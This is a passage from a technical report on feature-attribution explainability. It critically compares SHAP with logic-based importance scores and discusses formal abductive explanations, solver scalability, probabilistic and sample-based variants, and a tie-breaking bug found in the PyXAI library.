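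| Dataset and model | Features | Random rankings | Overlap, signed | Overlap, unsigned | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic regression | 14 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral, logistic regression | 6 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris, decision tree | 4 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6, decision tree | 6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
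| connect_4, nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase, nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf, nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1, boosted trees | 166 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000, boosted trees | 85 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna, boosted trees | 180 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
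| MNIST, neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results. That describes MNIST well, but on all ten tabular datasets the overlap was higher than for random rankings, often several times higher. On iris, it was close to the maximum.

Identical rankings have an overlap of only 0.97, because the weights in the formula add up to 31/32. On iris, where the sum stops at four features, the maximum is 0.94. The researchers assume the maximum is 1 and call it surprising that no overlap reached it. The highest overlaps they report for single predictions are 0.97 on mux6 and 0.94 on iris, so on some predictions the two programs probably ranked the top features identically.

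The measure is also very sensitive to order. If two lists rank the same top five features in opposite orders, their overlap is 0.12. Ties may lower it further, because nuSHAP gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero. If a prediction has only three relevant features, the fourth and fifth places are arbitrary.

The results for mux6 and corral are the easiest to interpret. Each dataset has six binary features, so there are only 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained nearly all of them. Sampling gaps can therefore explain little of the disagreement, and most of it must come from the different definitions of importance. For MNIST, the sample of about 2,900 images is a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so the result may reflect the sample as much as it reflects SHAP.

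nuSHAP was faster on six datasets and slower on five. But it reused inputs that SHAP had already drawn, so its times may leave out the work of running the model on them. In a July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, called nuSHAP "still a prototype" and said that SHAP "produces results of very poor quality". The overlaps support that verdict only for someone who already accepts nuSHAP's scores as the correct ones.

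### Counting explanations instead

Abductive explanations can also produce scores without Shapley's formula. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) scores a feature by the share of an instance's abductive explanations that contain it. A weighted version divides one point equally among the features in each explanation, so a feature gets more from a shorter explanation.

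For example, suppose a bank approves anyone who has an income, or who has both a guarantor and a house. An applicant with all three has two abductive explanations, {income} and {guarantor, house}. The scores are:

| Score | Income | Guarantor | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of explanations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted share | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Corrected Shapley score | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The simple share doesn't show that income is enough by itself. But a share of 1 does show that changing the feature alone can alter the prediction, because the feature is in every abductive explanation. The corrected Shapley score doesn't show this. Suppose an applicant has both an income and a guarantor. If the bank requires both, each has a share of 1, and if either is enough, each has a share of 1/2. The corrected Shapley scores are 1/2 each under both rules, even though losing the guarantor would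 change the decision only under the first.

Létoffé and colleagues proved that the corrected scores stay the same if a set is instead worth 1 when changing its features can alter the prediction. This is because the feature that makes the difference in a given order of the features also makes the difference under the new definition when that order is reversed. Two rules therefore get the same scores if the abductive explanations of one are the contrastive explanations of the other, and vice versa.

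Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, proved that the number of explanations containing a feature, known in voting research as the Holler–Packel index, is the only score that satisfies one list of axioms. They also proved that the weighted count, known as the Deegan–Packel index, is the only score that satisfies another. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, object that even the Deegan–Packel index lacks a few properties they consider important, though they found it harder to construct simple cases where its results are clearly unsatisfactory.

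*Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for instances with too many abductive explanations to list. The search can stop at any time. It repeatedly picks a minimal set of features that intersects every abductive explanation found so far, then checks whether changing only those features can alter the prediction. If it can, the set is a contrastive explanation. If not, the remaining features are sufficient for the prediction, and the program reduces them to a new abductive explanation. When the search stops early, the estimate depends on which explanations it has found by then.

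### Giving credit for partial progress

A value function that only takes the values 0 and 1 gives every insufficient set 0, whether the set leaves one way to alter the prediction or thousands. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) count, for each contrastive explanation, the inputs that alter the prediction by changing exactly its features. A set of known features receives this count as weight if it contains at least one of those features, because fixing any of them rules out all those inputs.

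In the paper's example, a model has three features and the contrastive explanations are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, with 1, 4 and 2 such inputs respectively. The Shapley version divides each count equally between the two features in the explanation, then divides each feature's total by three, the number of contrastive explanations. Feature 1 gets $(1/2+4/2)/3 = 5/6$, feature 2 gets 1/2 and feature 3 gets 1. The 0/1 value function would give all three features 1/3, because any two of them are sufficient. A version based on the Banzhaf value gives the same scores as the Shapley version here and differs only when a contrastive explanation has more than two features.

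Huang and colleagues proved that these scores, too, are zero for irrelevant features and only for those. They are quick to calculate for decision trees, taking 0.009 seconds on average for a tree trained on a reoffending dataset. For boosted trees on a vehicle dataset, they took 493 seconds on average, compared with 433 for the weighted share of explanations and 0.001 for SHAP.

The new Banzhaf-based score often ranked features differently from the weighted share, although both come from the same logical definitions. For one defendant in the reoffending data, both scores and SHAP gave the same top four features (age, prison violations, prior offences and whether the crime was against property), but in different orders. If two logic-based scores can differ this much, a difference between SHAP and one of them is weak evidence that SHAP is wrong.

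### What the repair loses

Corrected scores don't show whether a feature counted for or against an outcome. The existing customer whom the bank refused for lack of income now scores 0 for being a customer, instead of a positive score. That helps someone who only wants to know what to change, but it leaves out what counted in favour of approval.

The corrected scores also lose the size of each feature's effect. Take the model $10x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the instance (1,1). The SHAP scores are 5 and 0.5. If any change in the output counts, both features are necessary to guarantee an output of 11, so each gets a corrected score of 1/2. If we ignore changes of up to 1, the corrected scores become 1 and 0. No choice of tolerance reproduces the ten-to-one ratio of the SHAP scores. In a linear model with 30 features that all affect the output, each feature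 would get 1/30 if any change counts, so the scores would not rank the features.

Value independence requires that renaming the outputs leave the scores unchanged, so the scores cannot depend on whether an output changed by 1 or by 10. This requirement is sensible when the outputs are labels, such as animal species, but strange when they are quantities such as house prices, because the size of the change then matters.

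The two kinds of score also use different information. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in 2023 that adding a feature to a set that is already sufficient leaves the expected output unchanged, so SHAP scores come entirely from what features add to insufficient sets. The corrected scores count only the additions that make an insufficient set sufficient. They therefore give a feature no credit for raising the probability of the prediction from 10% to 99%, but full credit for raising it from 99% to 100%.

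### Is relevance a fair test?

Létoffé and colleagues count scores as misleading only if they break the relevance rule, and they build their value function from sufficient sets, which also define relevance. Their proof that the new scores never mislead is correct, and it usefully shows that the method meets its specification. But it gives no independent reason to think that the relevance rule captures importance.

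The rule also does not determine how to rank the relevant features. Dividing one point equally among them and giving every other feature zero would satisfy all three design properties. Only the additivity axiom rules out equal division, and it is hard to apply here because the sum of two sufficiency tests equals 2 when we know every feature, so it is not a sufficiency test for any prediction. In the loan example, anyone who prefers 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to the weighted shares needs a further argument, such as the analogy with voting.

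A less circular test would start from something people want to do with the scores. For example, researchers could show declined applicants different feature rankings and measure how quickly they find a change that leads to approval. The experiments with nuSHAP and the 2025 scores compare only rankings and running times.

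## Do logic-based explanations meet their own standard?

Critics of LIME, Anchors and SHAP object that these tools guarantee nothing about a model's predictions. An abductive explanation comes with a guarantee, but it helps people only if a computer can find it in reasonable time, a person can read it, and the software that computes it works correctly.

### How a solver finds an explanation

As in the pit viper example, the program translates the model into logical constraints and adds a constraint requiring a different prediction. It then adds one removable constraint per feature, which fixes the feature at the instance's value. These constraints contradict each other because the model gives only one prediction for each input. The program keeps removing feature constraints as long as the rest still contradict each other. The features whose constraints remain form an abductive explanation.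 Computer scientists call the remaining constraints a minimal unsatisfiable subset, and they had algorithms for finding such subsets before anyone used them to explain predictions.

Marques-Silva used a small decision tree as an example in a July 2026 talk. If $x_1 = 0$, the tree outputs 1 when $x_2$ or $x_4$ is 1. If $x_1 = 1$, it outputs the value of $x_3$. The instance is (0,0,1,1), with output 1. If the solver tries the features in numerical order, the checks go as follows:

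| Feature to release | Features still fixed | Input with output 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none | release |
| 2 | 3, 4 | none | release |
| 3 | 4 | (1,0,0,1) | keep |
| 4 | 3 | (0,0,1,0) | keep |

The explanation is {3,4}. The program needs to check each feature only once, because a feature that is necessary at one step stays necessary after the program releases others. But if the program starts with feature 4 and works backwards, it finds {1,4} instead. Both explanations are correct, and the order of the checks determines which one the user sees.

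A single decision can have several abductive explanations, and *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* calls this a major flaw. It gives an example with three: age together with purpose, credit alone, and bank alone. Someone who sees only "credit" cannot tell that the other two exist. The complaint about decision trees is similar, because an arbitrary choice by the learning program decides which path an applicant sees.

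### Which models a solver can handle

The number of checks is modest, so the difficulty lies in each single check. Marques-Silva sorts common models into three groups:

| Finding one explanation | Models |
|---|---|
| Fast in every case | decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers |
| Hard in theory, efficient in practice | random forests, boosted trees, decision lists |
| Hard in theory and in practice | neural networks, Bayesian networks |

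A naive Bayes classifier gives each class a score by multiplying one factor per feature. With two classes, the log of the ratio of the scores is a sum with one term per feature. A program can therefore set each released feature to the value that counts most against the prediction, then check whether the prediction changes. In a random forest, a value that counts against the prediction in one tree may support it in another, so the solver has to search through combinations of values.

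That search could take exponentially long, but it rarely does. Marques-Silva compares it to the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, which takes exponential time in the worst case but is hardly ever slow in practice. Modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables, and Marques-Silva reports in a 2022 survey that exact explanations for random forests took less time to compute than heuristic ones. In tests by Yu and colleagues, exact explanations for boosted trees were also fast to compute.

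### Neural networks and the smaller guarantee

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) introduced the solver method for any model that can be written as constraints, including neural networks. In 2026, Marques-Silva wrote that there had been "no observable improvements" in computing plain abductive explanations for neural networks since those first experiments.

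A common type of neuron outputs zero if its weighted input is negative and passes the input on otherwise. A solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, and 100 neurons have more than $10^{30}$ combinations of cases. If the input can change only slightly, though, many neurons stay in the same case throughout. Researchers have therefore turned to a weaker guarantee, which covers only inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the instance:

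$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i \ \wedge\ \|x - v\| \le \varepsilon\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

Checking this condition is the same kind of problem as proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's prediction. The networks that programs can handle in such proofs have grown from fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 to around ten million in recent years.

VeriX, a system from 2023, computes explanations of this kind. It ranks the pixels of an image by how much they seem to affect the output, then tries to release them one at a time. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, present a faster successor, VeriX+. It tests pixels in batches, and if a whole batch can vary safely, it skips the individual checks. It also ranks the pixels by a guaranteed bound on the damage each could do, which leads to smaller explanations.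 These are the average sizes and times for one explanation:

| Task and network | VeriX, size | VeriX, seconds | VeriX+, size | VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 106 pixels | 439 | 101 pixels | 42 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 pixels | 1,898 | 356 pixels | 251 |
| Photos of objects, convolutional | 665 pixels | 1,617 | 554 pixels | 371 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway, transformer | 150 pixels | 749 | 91 pixels | 378 |
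| Film reviews, transformer | 20 tokens | 161 | 15 tokens | 37 |

In a separate comparison on the photos, a 2024 method by Yacine Izza and others took 41 minutes per explanation, while VeriX+ took eight. This is progress, but eight minutes is still slow for one small photo, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet scale to large language models.

The guarantee is also much narrower than the original one. In these tests, each released pixel could change by at most 5% of the brightness range for digits and 1% for signs and photos, so the guarantee for a traffic sign does not cover the same sign in the shade.

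A small distance can even make the explanation empty. Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns at least 30,000, and an applicant earns 50,000. If income can change by at most 10,000, the approval holds without fixing any feature, so the empty set is sufficient even though the decision depends entirely on income. Among correctly classified digits, 4% had empty explanations for an ordinary network and 52% for a network trained to resist small changes. Wu and colleagues left such cases out of their averages.

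For the film reviews, the allowed change is a small shift in the numbers that represent each word, and the shifted numbers may not correspond to any word. The average of 15 tokens also excludes reviews whose explanations had 50 or more, so it describes only the easier cases.

The size of an explanation can be informative even if nobody reads the explanation. When Wu and colleagues gave the digit network cropped photos and traffic signs, the explanations tended to be larger than those for real digits. Size alone separated digits from photos with an AUC of 0.93 and digits from signs with an AUC of 0.98, better than the network's confidence did.

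### Explanations too long to read

Each photo in that table has 1,024 pixels, so the average explanation contains more than half of them. If the guarantee had to cover all possible images, the smallest explanation would need at least as many pixels, because it would have to rule out every exception that the narrower guarantee rules out and many more.

A majority vote shows how strict the full guarantee can be. Suppose a model has 101 binary features and outputs 1 when at least 51 of them are 1. When all features are 1, every abductive explanation has 51 features, because with only 50 fixed, the other 51 could all be 0. If the features that aren't fixed are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, that almost never happens, and fixing just 16 features keeps the output at 1 for about 96% of inputs.

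*Probabilistic abductive explanations* take advantage of this. They require only that the prediction stay the same with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr\big[\kappa(x) = \kappa(v) \mid x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big] \ge \delta$$

With $\delta = 95\%$, the explanation in the example shrinks from 51 features to 16. But the calculation becomes harder, because a solver has to work out what share of all inputs are exceptions, whereas under the strict definition it can reject a set by finding just one. Stephan Wäldchen and others showed in 2021 that finding a small set of this kind is NP^PP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that involves searching for candidates and counting to test each one. According to *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024), the problem is NP-hard even for decision trees, whose ordinary abductive explanations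 are easy to find.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) consider exact computation unrealistic in most cases and propose algorithms for *locally minimal* explanations, from which no single feature can be dropped. These may still be longer than necessary. In the four-feature model from the start of the report, the empty set passes a threshold of 80%, but {1,2,3} is also locally minimal at that threshold because dropping any one feature takes it below 80%.

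The critics' relaxed condition is also the one Anchors sets for its rules. A logic-based program can still do better than Anchors if it calculates the probability reliably instead of estimating it from samples. But anyone who accepts probabilistic explanations can't reject an Anchors rule just because a solver found one exception.

### Explanations from a sample

Checking only a sample of inputs also avoids the hard computation. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) keeps the definition of an abductive explanation but replaces "all inputs" with "all inputs in the sample". The program no longer needs access to the model's internals, and it can test a set of features in one pass through the sample. nuSHAP relies on the same kind of test.

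Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has an income and no debt. There are eight possible kinds of applicant, and the sample contains four:

| Applicant | Income | Guarantor | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | no | no | refuse |
| Ben | yes | no | no | approve |
| Carla | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| David | yes | no | yes | refuse |

The correct explanation for Ana's refusal is "no income and no guarantor", because she would have been approved with a guarantor. In the sample, "no income" looks like a sufficient reason because both approved applicants have an income and nobody has a guarantor but no income.

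*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) calls explanations computed from a sample of inputs "optimistic", because new rows can show that an explanation needs more features, but never fewer. In the paper's example, feature 1 looks sufficient by itself in a sample of seven of the 16 possible inputs, but the full table shows that feature 2 is also needed. A decision tree trained on those seven rows tests only feature 1, yet the sample also gives {2,4} as an explanation. That explanation is wrong for the tree, because at (0,1,1,1) features 2 and 4 have the required values but the tree outputs the other class.

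Their algorithm compares the instance with every row that has a different prediction and notes which features differ. An explanation must include at least one differing feature for each such row. Finding one explanation takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features, but finding the smallest is NP-hard. On 30 datasets with up to 250 features and from 1,000 to over a million rows, finding one explanation took at most 71 seconds. That figure excludes listing all contrastive explanations beforehand, which took almost nine hours on one dataset, although the algorithm can run without the list. The experiments tested explanations of the labels in existing datasets, not of a trained model's predictions.

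A sample can also produce explanations that contradict each other. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, proved that no method can satisfy all of these conditions on every sample:

- *Feasibility*: an explanation contains only values from the instance.
- *Success*: every prediction gets at least one explanation.
- *Irreducibility*: no explanation contains a feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary.
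- *Coherence*: explanations of two different predictions never both apply to the same input.

The four applicants are enough to show the conflict. Ben differs from Ana only in having an income, so any explanation of Ana's refusal must include her lack of one. In the sample, lacking an income is sufficient for refusal, so irreducibility excludes every other feature from the explanation. David differs from Carla only in lacking a guarantor, so by the same reasoning the only explanation of Carla's approval is "guarantor". For a fifth applicant with a guarantor and no income, Ana's explanation implies refusal and Carla's implies approval.

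Sample-based explanations can therefore clash, as in the fable of Clive and Bessie, though only for inputs outside the sample. Explanations that hold for all inputs cannot clash, because no input has two predictions. Amgoud and colleagues show that a sample-based method can also avoid clashes if it gives up irreducibility. It could then explain Ana's refusal with "no income and no guarantor". They describe fast methods of this kind, but the explanations contain some redundancy, which is the fault that the critics found in decision trees.

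### Bugs in the explainer

A program can fail to follow a definition that has been proved sound. PyXAI is a public library that computes logic-based explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) write that working from the model itself ensures that the library's explanations are faithful. In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported that PyXAI had returned incorrect explanations, and many more that contained redundant features.

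In PyXAI's *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, the developers concede one real error. A random forest with an even number of trees can produce a tied vote, and PyXAI applied the wrong rule for breaking ties. Suppose a forest of four trees predicts "approve" and counts a tie as "refuse". A set of features that guarantees only two votes for approval is insufficient, but a program that counts ties as approvals would accept it. The developers say such cases seem infrequent and would probably be rarer in larger forests. They fixed the error in version 1.1.1.

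They attribute most of the other discrepancies to differing definitions. In their example, a model gives a positive answer if $A$ is above 5 and at most 30, or if $A$ is above 5 and $B$ is false. The instance has $A = 25$ and $B$ false. Under the critics' definition, holding $A$ at 25 guarantees the answer, so $\{A\}$ is the only abductive explanation and any mention of $B$ is redundant. PyXAI instead builds explanations from the conditions in the trees, and finds two: "$A$ above 5 and at most 30", and "$A$ above 5 and $B$ false". The second also covers someone with $A = 40$ and $B$ false, which the other explanations do not.

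The difference matters more for contrastive explanations. The critics' definition gives $\{A\}$, which is correct but doesn't show that changing $A$ from 25 to 26 would leave the prediction the same. PyXAI reports that $A$ must either fall to 5 or below, or rise above 30 while $B$ becomes true. If $A$ is a patient's age, only the second option is possible.

The developers argue that nobody can judge an algorithm's correctness against a specification it was not meant to meet. They are right about the redundant features, but defenders of LIME and SHAP can make the same argument, since neither tool is meant to produce a sufficient set. The argument does not cover the tie-breaking error, which broke the guarantee of sufficiency.

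Marques-Silva accepts that formal guarantees matter only if people can check the software for bugs, and mentions some work on certified explainers, which come with a computer-checked proof that their answers satisfy the definition. Such a proof could rule out mistakes in the search for an explanation. It would not necessarily catch an error like the one in PyXAI, because if the logical description of the forest contains the wrong tie rule, the program can produce provably correct explanations of the wrong model. A simple extra test is to generate inputs that match an explanation and run them through the model the bank actually uses. If any prediction differs from the one being explained, something is wrong, but the test can miss errors.

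### Evidence from users

Few studies, if any, seem to have tested whether logic-based explanations help people understand a model. Researchers mostly report running times and explanation sizes. Wu and colleagues treat smaller explanations as better, but acknowledge that there is no consensus on this measure and suggest testing explanations with people in future.

The closest evidence is Ribeiro and colleagues' user study of Anchors, in which rules helped people more than linear explanations did. Abductive explanations have the same if-then form, so they might help too. But the Anchors rules weren't strictly guaranteed to hold, and they were probably shorter than guaranteed rules would have been. A useful experiment would give one group short rules with a few exceptions and another group longer rules with none, then compare how well each group predicts the model's output.
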